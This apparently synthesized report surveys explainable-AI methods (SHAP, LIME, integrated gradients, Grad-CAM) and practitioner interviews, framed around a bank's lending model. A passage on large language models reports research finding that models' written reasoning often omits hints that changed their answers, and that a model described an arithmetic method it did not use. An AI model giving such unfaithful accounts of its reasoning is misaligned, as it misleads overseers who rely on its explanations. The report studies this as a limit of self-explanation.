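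Main effects are on the diagonal, and each row adds up to the feature's ordinary SHAP value. The two entries of 0.060 are halves of the extra 0.12 that comes from the interaction between late payments and debt ratio. A loan officer can now see that more than a quarter of this applicant's added risk comes from having both problems at once.

Including pairwise interactions makes an explanation longer and slower to compute. A table of 303 columns has 45,753 pairs, and TreeSHAP's original method for interactions takes about M times as long as ordinary SHAP values for M features. The pairwise values also have to account for any interactions of three or more features. An analyst might first use interaction strength to check whether interactions are a problem, then look only at the pairs with the strongest interactions.

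### Should the bank use an interpretable model instead?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation that matched a black box on every input would be as complicated as the black box, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs, and its reader cannot tell which. Rudin also argued that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones on carefully prepared tables with meaningful columns. Many models usually fit a dataset about equally well, so one of them is likely to be interpretable.

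The argument about error is strongest against explanations meant to reproduce the model, such as a short tree that imitates the 500 boosted ones. It is weaker against a partial dependence plot or an exact SHAP value, which can correctly answer a narrow question. But readers can be misled if they mistake that for the answer to a broader question, as the loan officer did with dollar loans. An interpretable model with a term for the two currencies together would have shown the pattern directly.

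Rudin limits the argument to high-stakes decisions. Sarkar points out that most uses of AI are likely to be mundane, and that building an explainable model for them may cost more than it is worth. The two views are compatible, and Rudin's argument applies to lenders because their decisions are clearly high-stakes.

The main reply to Rudin is that readable models lose accuracy, and Islam and colleagues say they usually do. Molnar and colleagues compared random forests with boosted models made only of one-feature curves. The table gives the models' mean squared errors, where lower is better.

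| Data | Linear regression | One-feature curves | Random forest | Extra error of curves over forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 629,144 | 539,538 | 478,115 | 13% |
| Boston house prices | 23.4 | 17.7 | 13.2 | 34% |
| Superconductors | 337.4 | 360.3 | 167.4 | 115% |
| Abalone | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 15% |

The forest performed best every time, but the table probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. On the superconductor and abalone data, the curves did worse than linear regression, even though they could have fitted straight lines. They also used only 14 of the 81 features in the superconductor data. Better tuning should therefore have narrowed the gap with the forest.

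The curve models also lacked the pair terms that explainable boosting machines can include, and Kaur and colleagues' interpretable model was about as accurate as gradient boosting on one census dataset. A bank that compares a readable model with boosted trees on its own borrowers should also test a pretrained network such as TabPFN, because if TabPFN beats the boosted trees, a readable model that only matches them would still be less accurate than TabPFN.

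A team can also compromise by limiting the complexity of its black box. Molnar and colleagues searched for models that predict the quality of 4,870 white wines on a scale from 0 to 10, balancing error against their three measures.

| Best model subject to | Type | Average error | Interaction strength | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Boosted trees, depth 8 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 11 |
| Interaction strength of at most 0.2 | Boosted trees, depth 3 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 11 |
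| Straight-line effects | Support vector machine | 0.58 | 0 | 11 |
| At most seven features | Single decision tree | 0.59 | 0.20 | 4 |

One-feature curves don't capture 64% of the variation in the most accurate model's predictions. Using shallower trees reduces that share to 20%, but makes predictions less accurate by 0.11 points of wine quality. A team that relies on partial dependence plots might accept the lower accuracy, but a team that only needs to rank wines accurately would not.

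A readable model can also give a false picture of the data. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the relationship more curved, their linear model began to put weight on irrelevant features, even where it predicted as well as boosted trees. Such a model could mislead a bank that wanted to learn what causes default. But the weights would still show exactly what the model used, so an analyst checking it before deployment could spot and question an irrelevant feature.

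## Explaining models of text and images, including language models

A loan officer can understand a SHAP chart because a column such as debt ratio means the same thing for every borrower. Images and text have no such columns. In photographs of applicants' payslips, the pixel 40 rows down and 60 across may show part of a salary figure in one photograph and the edge of a desk in the next. A colour photograph of only 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and changing one of them rarely changes a prediction.

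A word's meaning depends on the words around it. Suppose a model reads the sentence "I have not missed a payment" in an applicant's letter and predicts a 6% risk of default. An analyst then hides words and records the new predictions.

| What the model reads | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| I have not missed a payment | 6% |
| I have missed a payment | 30% |
| I have not a payment | 8% |
| I have a payment | 10% |

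The Shapley values are −13 points for "not" and +9 for "missed". They add up to −4, the gap between the first and last rows. But a loan officer who sees "missed" highlighted as a reason for concern may think the applicant missed a payment. If the analyst treats "not missed" as one feature, it gets −4 points and the misleading highlight disappears.

### Hiding patches and words

Like LIME, SHAP can hide whole patches of an image, or words and phrases in a text. *Explainable AI-Driven Analysis of Radiology Reports Using Text and Image Data* applies both methods to medical images and written reports. For the reports, SHAP shows which words push the classification towards "normal" or "abnormal".

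The analyst has to decide how large the patches should be. A payslip cut into four patches has only 16 subsets, but one patch may contain both the salary and the employer's logo, and the explanation can't separate them. With 50 patches, the software has to sample subsets, as it does for a wide table. Hiding a very small patch may not change the model's output, because neighbouring patches reveal what it showed.

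Something also has to replace the hidden part, and, as with tables, the choice of replacement can change the explanation. Software can turn an image patch grey, blur it or fill it with an average colour, and it can delete a word or put a marker in its place. Deleting a word can produce a sentence that applicants don't write, such as "I have not a payment", and the model's prediction for it may be as arbitrary as its prediction for an impossible borrower in a table with correlated columns. On an X-ray, a grey patch might look like disease.

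### Integrated gradients

Practitioners can also explain a neural network using its gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input number changes. This method doesn't require hiding any of the input. Deep-learning libraries already include the calculation because developers use the same kind to train networks. The simplest gradient-based explanation, a saliency map, colours each pixel by the size of its gradient.

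Saliency maps fail when the output has levelled off, which *DLBacktrace* (2024) calls the saturation problem. Suppose a network scores chest X-rays for pneumonia using the clouding in the left lung, a, and the right lung, b, each measured from 0 to 1. Its score is 3a + b, capped at 1. If a and b are both 1, slightly less clouding in either lung would leave the score at 1, so both gradients are 0 and the map is blank.

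Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, solves this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one. For input i, the share is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here f is the network's output, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α is the position along the path from x′ to x. In practice the software averages the gradients at a limited number of points on the path. Four points are enough for the X-ray, with a baseline of no clouding in either lung.

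| Position on the path (α) | Score | Gradient for left lung | Gradient for right lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **0.75** | **0.25** |

Both inputs rise from 0 to 1, so their integrated-gradients shares equal their average gradients, 0.75 and 0.25. Shapley values with the same baseline would be 0.5 each, because clouding in either lung alone is enough for the maximum score. With both methods, the shares add up to the difference between the baseline score of 0 and the patient's score of 1, but integrated gradients gives more credit to the lung that raises the score faster.

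*Explainable AI in healthcare* (Aravindkumar, Ramadoss and colleagues, 2026) describes two guarantees behind the method. First, if changing an input can change the prediction, that input must get a share of the credit for it. Second, two networks that compute the same function must get the same explanation, even if they are built differently. The most common version of TreeSHAP lacks the second guarantee.

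The choice of baseline still matters. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a share of exactly zero, because the formula multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. That is a poor result when the symptom in a photograph is a dark spot. Text needs a further step because networks turn each word into a list of numbers. The analyst adds up the shares of those numbers to get one share per word. The intermediate points on the path don't correspond to any real words.

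The calculation also takes longer than the one for a saliency map. For example, with 50 points on the path, it needs 50 gradient calculations instead of one. It needs access to the network's weights, so a bank couldn't use it on a vendor's model that returns only answers.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces heatmaps for convolutional networks, a common type of image model. These networks slide small filters over an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers showing where the filter's pattern occurs. To explain why a network classified an X-ray as pneumonia, Grad-CAM takes these steps:

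1. Run the X-ray through the network and keep the feature maps from the last convolutional layer.
2. Calculate the gradient of the pneumonia score for every cell of every map.
3. Average the gradients over each map to get that map's weight.
4. Multiply each map by its weight, add the results, and set negative totals to zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the X-ray and lay it on top as a heatmap.

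If Aₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖ its weight, the heatmap before enlargement is max(0, Σ wₖAₖ).

For example, suppose there are two maps with four cells each. The first responds to cloudy tissue and has values of 4 at the top left, 1 at the bottom left and 0 elsewhere. The second responds to clear tissue and has values of 2 at the top right and bottom left and 0 elsewhere. If their weights are 0.5 and −0.5, the weighted totals are 2 at the top left, −1 at the top right, −0.5 at the bottom left and 0 at the bottom right. The heatmap highlights only the top left, where the total is positive, and leaves out the clear tissue that counted against pneumonia.

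Grad-CAM needs only one gradient calculation. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning for CT-Based Chronic Rhinosinusitis Classification* attributes its popularity in medical imaging to developers not having to modify their network. But its maps have low resolution. If the last layer has a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-by-224-pixel image. This is consistent with the warning in *Comparative evaluation of explainable vision models for bone tumour detection on radiographs* that Grad-CAM can highlight small features poorly. Newer versions such as Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM are designed to produce sharper maps.

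Heatmaps are good at exposing when a model relies on the wrong part of an image. Aravindkumar and colleagues cite a network that detected pneumonia partly from metal tokens that hospitals place in the X-ray frame. It was accurate overall but did worse on images from elsewhere. A bright corner on a heatmap would reveal this fault. A bright patch on a lung is harder to interpret, because it shows which area the network used but not what it detected there.

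*Opening the Black-Box* (2024), a review of work with satellite and aerial images, describes a case in which heatmaps led to a better model. Beker and colleagues trained a network on simulated images to detect ground movement around volcanoes. On real images, Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the network misclassified certain patterns as volcanic movement because the simulated data lacked them. They then trained it further on a mix of simulated and real data that contained these patterns, and its predictions improved.

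The same review covers tests of whether heatmaps are faithful, with mixed results. One team found that Grad-CAM's faithfulness was low. Its maps did change when the team altered the network's weights or scrambled the training labels, so they were not just outlining shapes in the image. Another team compared ten methods on land-cover images and found that none was clearly best. Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that covers up parts of the image were the most stable under small changes to the input, but their maps were coarse. *Segmentation-Free 3D Deep Learning* adds that heatmaps can differ substantially between networks trained on the same task.

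### What published applications use

Reviews of published work give the best counts of methods by type of data. The broadest, *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024), covers 512 journal articles from January 2021 to February 2024. SHAP and LIME were the most common methods for explaining single predictions. Studies of tabular data often used these two, while studies of images and other complex data frequently used Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and related methods. The review does not report a count of methods for each type of data.

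Medical reviews found the same pattern. Of the 36 healthcare studies that Aravindkumar and colleagues reviewed, 21 used SHAP, about 12 used Grad-CAM (mainly on images) and about 11 used LIME. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) reviewed 62 studies and reported Grad-CAM mostly for images, SHAP and LIME for structured data, and attention weights for text and genetic sequences. Attention weights are numbers inside some networks that set how much the network uses each part of the input when it processes another part.

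Narrower reviews give more exact figures. Three cover images: *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* and *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, which covers ordinary photographs. *Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction* (2024) covers several kinds of data, and *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* covers speech.

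| Data | What the review counted | SHAP | LIME | Grad-CAM and close variants | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental images | 76 uses of a method | 6 | Not given | 36 (Grad-CAM only) | Attention maps 9 |
| 3D medical scans | 32 studies | 2 | Not given | 21 | Layer-wise relevance propagation 5, integrated gradients or saliency 4 |
| Photographs of the mouth | 47 studies with an explanation | 3 | 1 | 31 | Attention maps 5, saliency 3 |
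| Breast cancer data | About 30 studies | 13 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Speech | Studies using each method | 7 | 2 | Not given | Attention 3 |

Grad-CAM's lead on images is too large and consistent to be an accident of one review, but the type of model seems to matter as well as the type of data. None of the 13 breast cancer studies that used SHAP used it with deep learning. In the speech studies, researchers applied SHAP to random forests and boosted trees as well as neural networks. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* includes a study in which researchers used a neural network to turn scans into columns of numbers, classified them with XGBoost and explained the result with SHAP. Although they started with complex image data, they used a tool familiar from tables because the last step was a set of trees.

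The model and data also limit the choice of method. Grad-CAM can't run on tree-based models, and SHAP has to run the model on many masked copies of an image to explain it. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* cites the need for sampling as a reason SHAP and LIME have spread more slowly than Grad-CAM in its field. Of 19 studies from 2026 in that field, 9 used Grad-CAM. Researchers there now routinely combine the three methods.

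Most of these reviews selected papers because they contained an explanation, so they can't show how common explanations are. Reviews of a medical task give a better estimate. An explanation method was used in 40 of 213 studies of brain tumour scans (19%) and 47 of 127 studies of mouth photographs (37%).

Most studies that use explanations do not test them. Over 58% of the 512 papers reviewed in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI* did not evaluate their explanations, and about 19% used a quantitative measure. Abbas and colleagues found that 16 of 62 clinical studies checked faithfulness, which is how closely explanations match the model. The review *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* found no study that measured it.

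Published papers also differ from workplace practice. Researchers have to satisfy journal reviewers, who may expect a heatmap, and companies have little reason to publish their internal checks. Many of the papers describe models that nobody uses in a clinic. In Abbas and colleagues' review, only 18 of 62 studies reported feedback from doctors, usability tests or a pilot, and none of Aravindkumar and colleagues' 36 studies reported testing its model on data from another source. Health research dominates *Recent Applications of Explainable AI*, while finance accounts for 1% of its neural-network applications. Counts from published papers are therefore good evidence of what researchers do with medical images but weak evidence of what banks do with letters.

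### Interviews with people who explain language systems

Between December 2023 and September 2024, Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language-processing systems. The paper's list of participants shows ten in industry and five at universities, but another passage gives nine and six, perhaps because one of the ten worked in a research lab.

SHAP-based methods were the most common, with eight users, followed by LIME with seven and gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients with six. All 15 people used SHAP or LIME, including the six who used gradient-based methods. Eight and seven add up to 15, so nobody used both SHAP and LIME if the counts are complete, but the paper's wording suggests that some did. Three people added other methods, such as attention scores or readable decision trees, mostly to get another type of explanation or to compare results.

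The researchers contacted 94 people and looked specifically for experience with explanations, so these figures don't show that everyone who builds language systems uses SHAP or LIME. Most of the projects interviewees described also involved classification, such as detecting hate speech or matching CVs to jobs. SHAP and LIME suit a classifier, which returns one score for a whole text, much better than a system that writes several paragraphs.

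Eleven of the 15 interviewees said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. Seven interviewees worked on projects where explanations were a firm requirement, five on projects where they were an extra feature, and three on projects where they were neither, so some of the dissatisfied interviewees had to deliver explanations. Interviewees most valued faithfulness and simplicity, but they had no agreed way to measure an explanation's quality and few datasets in which people had marked the correct reasons.

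Dhaini and colleagues list ten obstacles, drawing mainly on the industry interviews:

- People lack shared definitions and guidelines for explanations.
- Clients and colleagues may not understand an explanation that is clear to its author.
- Regulations such as the EU's AI Act leave the requirements unclear.
- Explanations take a lot of computing power and memory.
- The resulting delays make some systems hard to use in real time.
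- Large language models are too big for the usual methods.
- Readable models often perform worse.
- Nobody agrees on how to evaluate explanations.
- Some packages are poorly maintained.
- Explanations are harder to produce in languages other than English and harder to judge in an unfamiliar field such as medicine.

The complaint about maintenance is consistent with the lime package being dormant. Interviewees also wanted tools that could explain text generation, because existing ones mostly handle a fixed set of classification tasks.

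*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that used SHAP and LIME to explain a neural network to cybersecurity analysts who worked outside machine learning. The network, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, classified Python files by whether they contained machine-learning code. The team showed the analysts each file with the words that counted for or against the classification highlighted. In some files, SHAP marked words as strong evidence for the classification while LIME marked the same words as strong evidence against it. The team had hoped that using two methods would make the explanations more robust, but the disagreements confused the analysts and may have made them distrust the model.

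The highlights still prompted useful questions. One user asked whether the model should rely on words like "def" and "print", which appear in all sorts of Python code. Others wrongly expected SHAP and LIME to retrain the model and correct its mistakes. The team based these observations on demonstrations and had not yet run a formal evaluation.

### What developers can use for large language models

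Suppose the bank replaces its classifier with an agent, a large language model that uses software tools to carry out several steps. The agent reads the applicant's file, looks up records and writes a recommendation. Its output is a page of text instead of one number, and the bank may be renting the model from a company that keeps its weights secret. If the agent recommends a refusal, developers can choose from five broad kinds of evidence about why.

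| Evidence | What it shows | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token attribution | Which parts of the input affected the answer | Many runs on altered input, or the weights for gradient methods |
| The model's stated reasons | An account in words | The text output |
| Agent logs | Which records and tools the agent used | The records of the system that runs the agent |
| Tests on varied inputs | How the answer changes with the facts | Inputs and outputs |
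| Analysis of internal activations | What information the network holds and uses | The weights and internal signals |

Token attribution extends SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients to language models. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit of these models' input and output. The analyst first has to choose which output to explain, such as the probability of the word "refuse". Some models rented from a provider don't return probabilities, so the analyst has to estimate them by running the model many times.

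Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees considered these methods infeasible for large models. With 500 masked copies of a 2,000-token file, the model would have to process a million tokens to explain one word. The amount of computation depends on how finely the analyst divides the file. Removing each of ten paragraphs in turn takes ten extra runs, which any bank could manage, but it would miss cases where two paragraphs contain the same fact.

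A faster calculation wouldn't remove the doubts about faithfulness. Leemann and colleagues, whose 2024 work Dhaini and colleagues cite, proved that transformers, the networks behind language models, cannot represent the simple sums of word effects that many attribution methods assume. The "not missed" example shows the practical consequence. Attention weights are not a safe substitute, and the review of bone disease research warns that attention is not the same as explanation. They can still be informative in some cases. *Opening the Black-Box* describes a study in which a network that classified crops from a series of satellite images was almost as accurate when researchers retrained it on only the 15 dates with the most attention.

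A language model's own explanation is the easiest evidence to get, because a user only has to ask for it. It may also be the most misleading, because the model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't describe how it produced its answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may differ, but the bank can't assume that a model's explanation of a recommendation includes everything that influenced it.

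An agent's log records which files it opened, what it searched for and what came back. A complete log accurately shows what the agent did, but not why it did it or how it weighed what it found. The log can still disprove a stated reason. If the agent writes that the applicant's letter was unconvincing but the log shows that it never opened the letter, the letter can't have been the reason. A bank that runs its own agent can keep such a log, while a customer using a finished product has to rely on what the vendor provides.

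To test a model on varied inputs, the analyst changes one fact and checks whether the recommendation changes. This shows the model's actual behaviour, so it is faithful for the inputs tested, but it may not hold for other applicants. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the analyst also has to repeat each test. Suppose the model refuses an applicant in 45 of 100 runs, and in 30 of 100 after the analyst removes a mention of being a single parent. That gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With the same refusal rates but only 20 runs of each version, the gap would be about one standard error.

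Researchers can analyze a network's internal activations, the signals it computes while processing an input. In the simplest version, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from those signals, such as whether the applicant is a single parent. A successful probe shows that the signals contain this information, but not that it affected the recommendation. To test whether it did, researchers change the signals that carry the information and check whether the recommendation changes.

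Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used more detailed methods of this kind in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one group of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. No one could have noticed this contradiction from the text alone. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a bank couldn't rely on it to explain every refusal. A bank that rents its model couldn't use the method at all, because it requires access to the model's internals.

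### What developers of these systems do use

Many methods exist for explaining these models, but there is much less evidence about what practitioners do. For *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine people about how they judge the explanations that language models, including those that also read images, write for their own answers. Five were research scientists at large technology companies, two were PhD students and two were professors. Three had not evaluated explanations directly and drew on their experience with related tasks, such as judging translations or summaries.

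All nine said that automated judges and metrics were becoming popular. An automated judge is usually another language model that scores the text. The five industry researchers said these judges were almost always the default for open-ended text, because the researchers have to work fast and human ratings are often impractical. The academics were more willing to collect human ratings, and one professor described checking automated scores against human ratings on a small subset.

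Interviewees found the scores hard to interpret and verify. A low score may mean that the explanation is bad or that the judge misread the evidence. Large datasets make the scores harder to verify because nobody has time to read every response. One researcher said, "In practice, we do not inspect every example," and described looking at a sample as unsatisfactory.

Five of the nine mentioned factual accuracy, more than mentioned any other quality. Factual accuracy differs from faithfulness. If the bank's model writes that an applicant's debt ratio is 45%, a judge can check the figure against the file, but a correct figure doesn't show that the model used it.

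Hossain and colleagues built a tool that uses three scores to rate explanations of a model's answers about images. The first is the share of the explanation's visual claims that a second model confirms. The second measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer over the alternatives, and the third measures how many of the relevant things in the image the explanation mentions. An explanation could score perfectly on all three and still be unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

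Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the tool, which shows how the scores are distributed and lets users open individual cases. Using it, they found more potential problems than they did with a spreadsheet-style display, though some preferred the simpler display for close reading. The test shows that better charts help people find suspicious explanations, but not that developers already work this way.

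The interviews with these nine people don't include usage figures for the other kinds of evidence. Dhaini and colleagues predicted that practitioners would move from SHAP and LIME to methods designed for large language models, but left the question to future work. Among the mostly academic respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, only small shares reported using explanations based on language models or analysis of a model's internals. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) has a section on explaining large language models, but a guide can only show which methods are available.

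These sources describe agent logs, tests on varied inputs and token attribution in large models, but they don't report how many people use each method. Logs may well be the most widely used of the three, since developers need them to find out why an agent failed. This is a guess based on how convenient logs are, and developers who keep them to fix crashes may never use them to explain a decision.

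## What practitioners do when data or models become more complex

Four interview studies come closest to showing whether practitioners change their approach as data and models become more complex. None was designed to study complexity, so the evidence comes from remarks people made while discussing other topics. Most of the people who described their tools had kept using the same ones. Those who did something different usually cited regulation, their audience or the risk of harm.

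*Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (Côté, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) analysed 36 of 42 interviews with practitioners about faults in their systems. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) draws on interviews with 17 people, mostly at start-ups. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews with 15 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland about explanation and certification, an independent check that a product meets a standard. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) is based on interviews with 20 people who work with AI in finance, held between April and November 2025.

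### Two people who saw explanations get worse

Two of Côté and colleagues' interviewees had noticed that explanations seemed to get worse as models became more complex, one as a model used more features and the other as it gained parameters. The second had also seen a Shapley value that was positive when it "should be negative", and said such results raise more questions than they answer.

An explanation with a surprising sign is less plausible but may still be faithful. Suppose the bank's model adds 0.6 points of risk for each point of debt ratio and subtracts 0.2 for each point of mortgage ratio, which is the part of the debt ratio that comes from mortgage payments. Larger mortgage payments raise both ratios, so each extra point adds 0.4 points of risk overall. SHAP values that follow the model's weights are still negative for an above-average mortgage ratio. Tables with more overlapping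 columns produce more of these surprising signs, so their explanations can seem less plausible without being less faithful.

Two remarks are also too few to show how common the experience is. Even if the 36 people were a random sample, a remark by one of them would be consistent with anything from under 0.1% to about 15% of practitioners sharing the experience. They were not a random sample, since 14 of the 42 worked at one Canadian company, MoovAI, and the researchers found most of the others through GitHub profiles. The interviews covered data collection, data preparation, and the evaluation, deployment and maintenance of models, but had no separate part on explanations, so the people who didn't mention complexity may not have thought of it.

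In a follow-up questionnaire, 21 practitioners rated how often they met each problem. Explanations that make no sense were among the more frequent problems, but the question included nothing about features or parameters.

Côté and colleagues write that practitioners who distrust explanation tools avoid them when the stakes are high. They give the example of one person who preferred interpretable models for an application under regulatory constraints. They do not report that either of the two other people, who noticed worse explanations, changed tools.

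### Keeping the tool and changing the presentation

Fresz and colleagues found that SHAP was common among their experts because it is open-source and easy to use. The experts knew the published criticisms of SHAP and doubted its reliability, but had no clear way to tell which method suited which application. People who choose a tool for convenience will probably keep it until it becomes inconvenient, for example by taking all night to run. Unfaithful SHAP charts probably won't prompt them to switch, because they take no more effort to produce than faithful ones.

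The fullest account of a team explaining a more complex model comes from a developer whom Evite and colleagues interviewed about a project in Asia. The developer's bank began scoring potential credit card customers with black-box models that used unusual data, such as how often people logged into its app or used cash machines. Its card base grew by 40%. Business colleagues could not follow the developer's SHAP plots because they were used to regression coefficients. The developer kept SHAP and grouped the features by hand according to whether their relationship with the score was linear, inverse or complex.

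That made the charts easier to discuss but left out useful detail. A feature is labelled "complex" when its effect curves or depends on other features, but a loan officer can't tell from the label how the effect varies. If a high debt ratio is risky only at low incomes, the officer needs to know that.

Another interviewee, at an AI vendor, used language models to turn Shapley values into readable text. This extra step can introduce errors, and a third interviewee stressed that people must keep checking the results by hand.

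Practitioners who work with different types of data can also keep the same explanation method and design new ways to present its results. A consulting company in Hopkins and Booth's study used Shapley values to increase customers' trust and had to design a separate interface for each data type. Its customers still did not know how to interpret the values.

### Switching to a model-specific method

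None of the interviewees' accounts describes switching from a model-agnostic tool to a model-specific one because the data or the model had become more complex. The researchers could easily have missed such a switch, because the name SHAP covers both kinds of method. If the bank replaces its boosted trees with a neural network, its analyst can no longer use TreeSHAP, which is model-specific, and may use KernelSHAP, which is model-agnostic. This is the reverse of the switch an observer might expect, and an analyst asked about tools would answer "SHAP" both before and after it.

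One bank developer in Evite and colleagues' study said that counterfactual explanations need a search that takes a great deal of computing when the model is big. A project manager at the same bank said that running explanations had not caused major costs, because the bank used AI on a small scale. Both remarks can be true, since costs depend on the method and on how many predictions people want explained. The study does not report that either person dropped a method because of cost.

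For some types of data, practitioners also have fewer explanation methods to switch to. Experts in Fresz and colleagues' study complained of a lack of thorough research on explanation methods for time series, such as a borrower's daily account balance.

### Choosing a simpler model

Fresz and colleagues' interviewees repeatedly called for simple, interpretable models wherever possible. Some objected that explanations of complex applications become too intricate to be useful. These are recommendations from experts, a third of whom research explanation methods, and they don't show how often project teams follow such advice.

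In finance, the choice depends heavily on what else the model has to achieve. Evite and colleagues asked each participant to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to give reasons. They did not analyse the rankings statistically, because the study was exploratory and the sample was small and hand-picked. A low rank could also mislead, since some people ranked compliance low only because they took it for granted. From the reasons people gave, Evite and colleagues conclude that finance professionals require any system to be accurate and compliant. Ease of understanding then decides whether colleagues will use it, while cost and speed limit what is feasible.

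SHAP may be so common in finance partly because it seems to let a bank keep an accurate black-box model and still satisfy its regulator, whether or not the explanation is faithful. A bank that won't give up accuracy can't easily switch to a weaker model that people can read, and its regulator makes it hard to deploy a black box with no explanation. Some interviewees were willing to lose some accuracy for a model they could explain, so not every bank faces this constraint.

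Two project managers told Evite and colleagues that the European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority do not allow black boxes, such as neural networks or complex boosted models, in decision-making. Both worked at the same bank, and other banks may read the rules differently. A bank that reads them this way will use simple models even if the rules are more permissive. The interviewee who certifies AI systems said only that a financial AI system without explainability would not get approval, so a black box with an explanation might still be approved.

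Surveys of explanation tools are likely to miss teams that respond to complexity by choosing a simpler model. If the bank decides against boosted trees and keeps its four-row tree, its analyst has no black box to explain and may report using no tool. Some of the nine people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey who used only interpretable models may have made this choice, but the survey did not record which alternatives they had rejected.

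Teams also simplify their models for reasons unrelated to explanation. One team described in Côté and colleagues' interviews preferred tree-based models to deep networks because they produce predictions faster, and removed unimportant features to reduce the load on its system. A pet-care start-up in Hopkins and Booth's study considered splitting its model of dog videos into simpler ones for each breed because performance dropped unpredictably whenever the team retrained on new data. We therefore can't tell why a team changed its model from a project record that shows only the change.

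A property company in the same study stopped using proprietary models because they were hard to inspect when something went wrong. The problem was limited access to the models, which a smaller model from the same supplier might not have solved. The regulators' surveys show that UK finance firms are adopting more generative AI, so any move towards simpler models is not the main trend in that sector.

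### Testing behaviour instead of explaining it

Five of Hopkins and Booth's 17 interviewees thought that examining sets of inputs and outputs gave them enough insight into a black box. One worked on a shopping recommendation model that began to recommend blurry pictures and strange content after the team adjusted it to get more clicks. The team then tested its recommendations more strictly. A SHAP chart might have shown which features raised the predicted number of clicks, but the fault was in the goal the team had set, and people could see that by looking at the recommendations.

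Hopkins and Booth note that Hong and colleagues, in earlier interviews, found this kind of probing insufficient for practitioners' needs. Those interviewees had experience with explanation methods, while most organisations in Hopkins and Booth's study had few resources and had not invested in explanation tools. Small teams may rely on testing because they can't afford the methods they would prefer.

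A related approach is to show users similar cases. One of Côté and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on a system that predicts house prices, showed users what similar houses were selling for. Another recommended telling users how accurate the model had been on similar cases. The bank could find the 200 past borrowers most like the applicant with a 34% predicted risk and report that 66 of them, or 33%, had defaulted. This would support the prediction but would not show how the model made it.

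Complexity makes these alternatives harder too. In a table with 303 columns, nearly all borrowers are about equally far from the applicant, so the 200 "most similar" ones may have little in common with that person. Tests also cover a smaller share of the possible inputs. With three features that each take ten values, the bank could test all 1,000 combinations, but with 20 such features there are 10²⁰, too many to test.

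Testers of ordinary software avoid testing every input by assuming that one test can represent a group of similar inputs. One of Fresz and colleagues' experts pointed out that this assumption fails for machine learning, because nobody knows where the groups begin and end. The bank might test debt ratios of 35% and 39%, find nothing wrong, and miss a jump in predicted risk at 40%.

Formal verification avoids this problem by proving that a model has a property for every input in a given range. The bank might want a proof that a higher debt ratio never lowers an applicant's predicted risk when the other features stay the same. The experts in Fresz and colleagues' study expected formal verification, along with estimates of how uncertain each prediction is, to matter more for certification than explanations. However, verification often takes too much computation for realistic neural networks,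 so it is also harder to use on complex models.

Two of the experts said explanations are poorly suited to certification because certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume the evidence is correct. A manufacturer could submit an unfaithful explanation in good faith, and the current process has no step for catching it. Other experts, especially those who had used explanations successfully, still wanted them as one piece of evidence among several, because explanations can expose defects early.

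### Using no explanation

Only one of Côté and colleagues' interviewees reported using explanation techniques in production to increase trust. But others had used Shapley values, and a team can rely on SHAP during development without showing its users the results. The finding is also consistent with a 2024 survey in which 81% of AI-using UK financial firms reported an explanation method, because that survey counted firms and included any use of a method. Most of the interviewees worked for information technology companies, and only 8% worked in finance.

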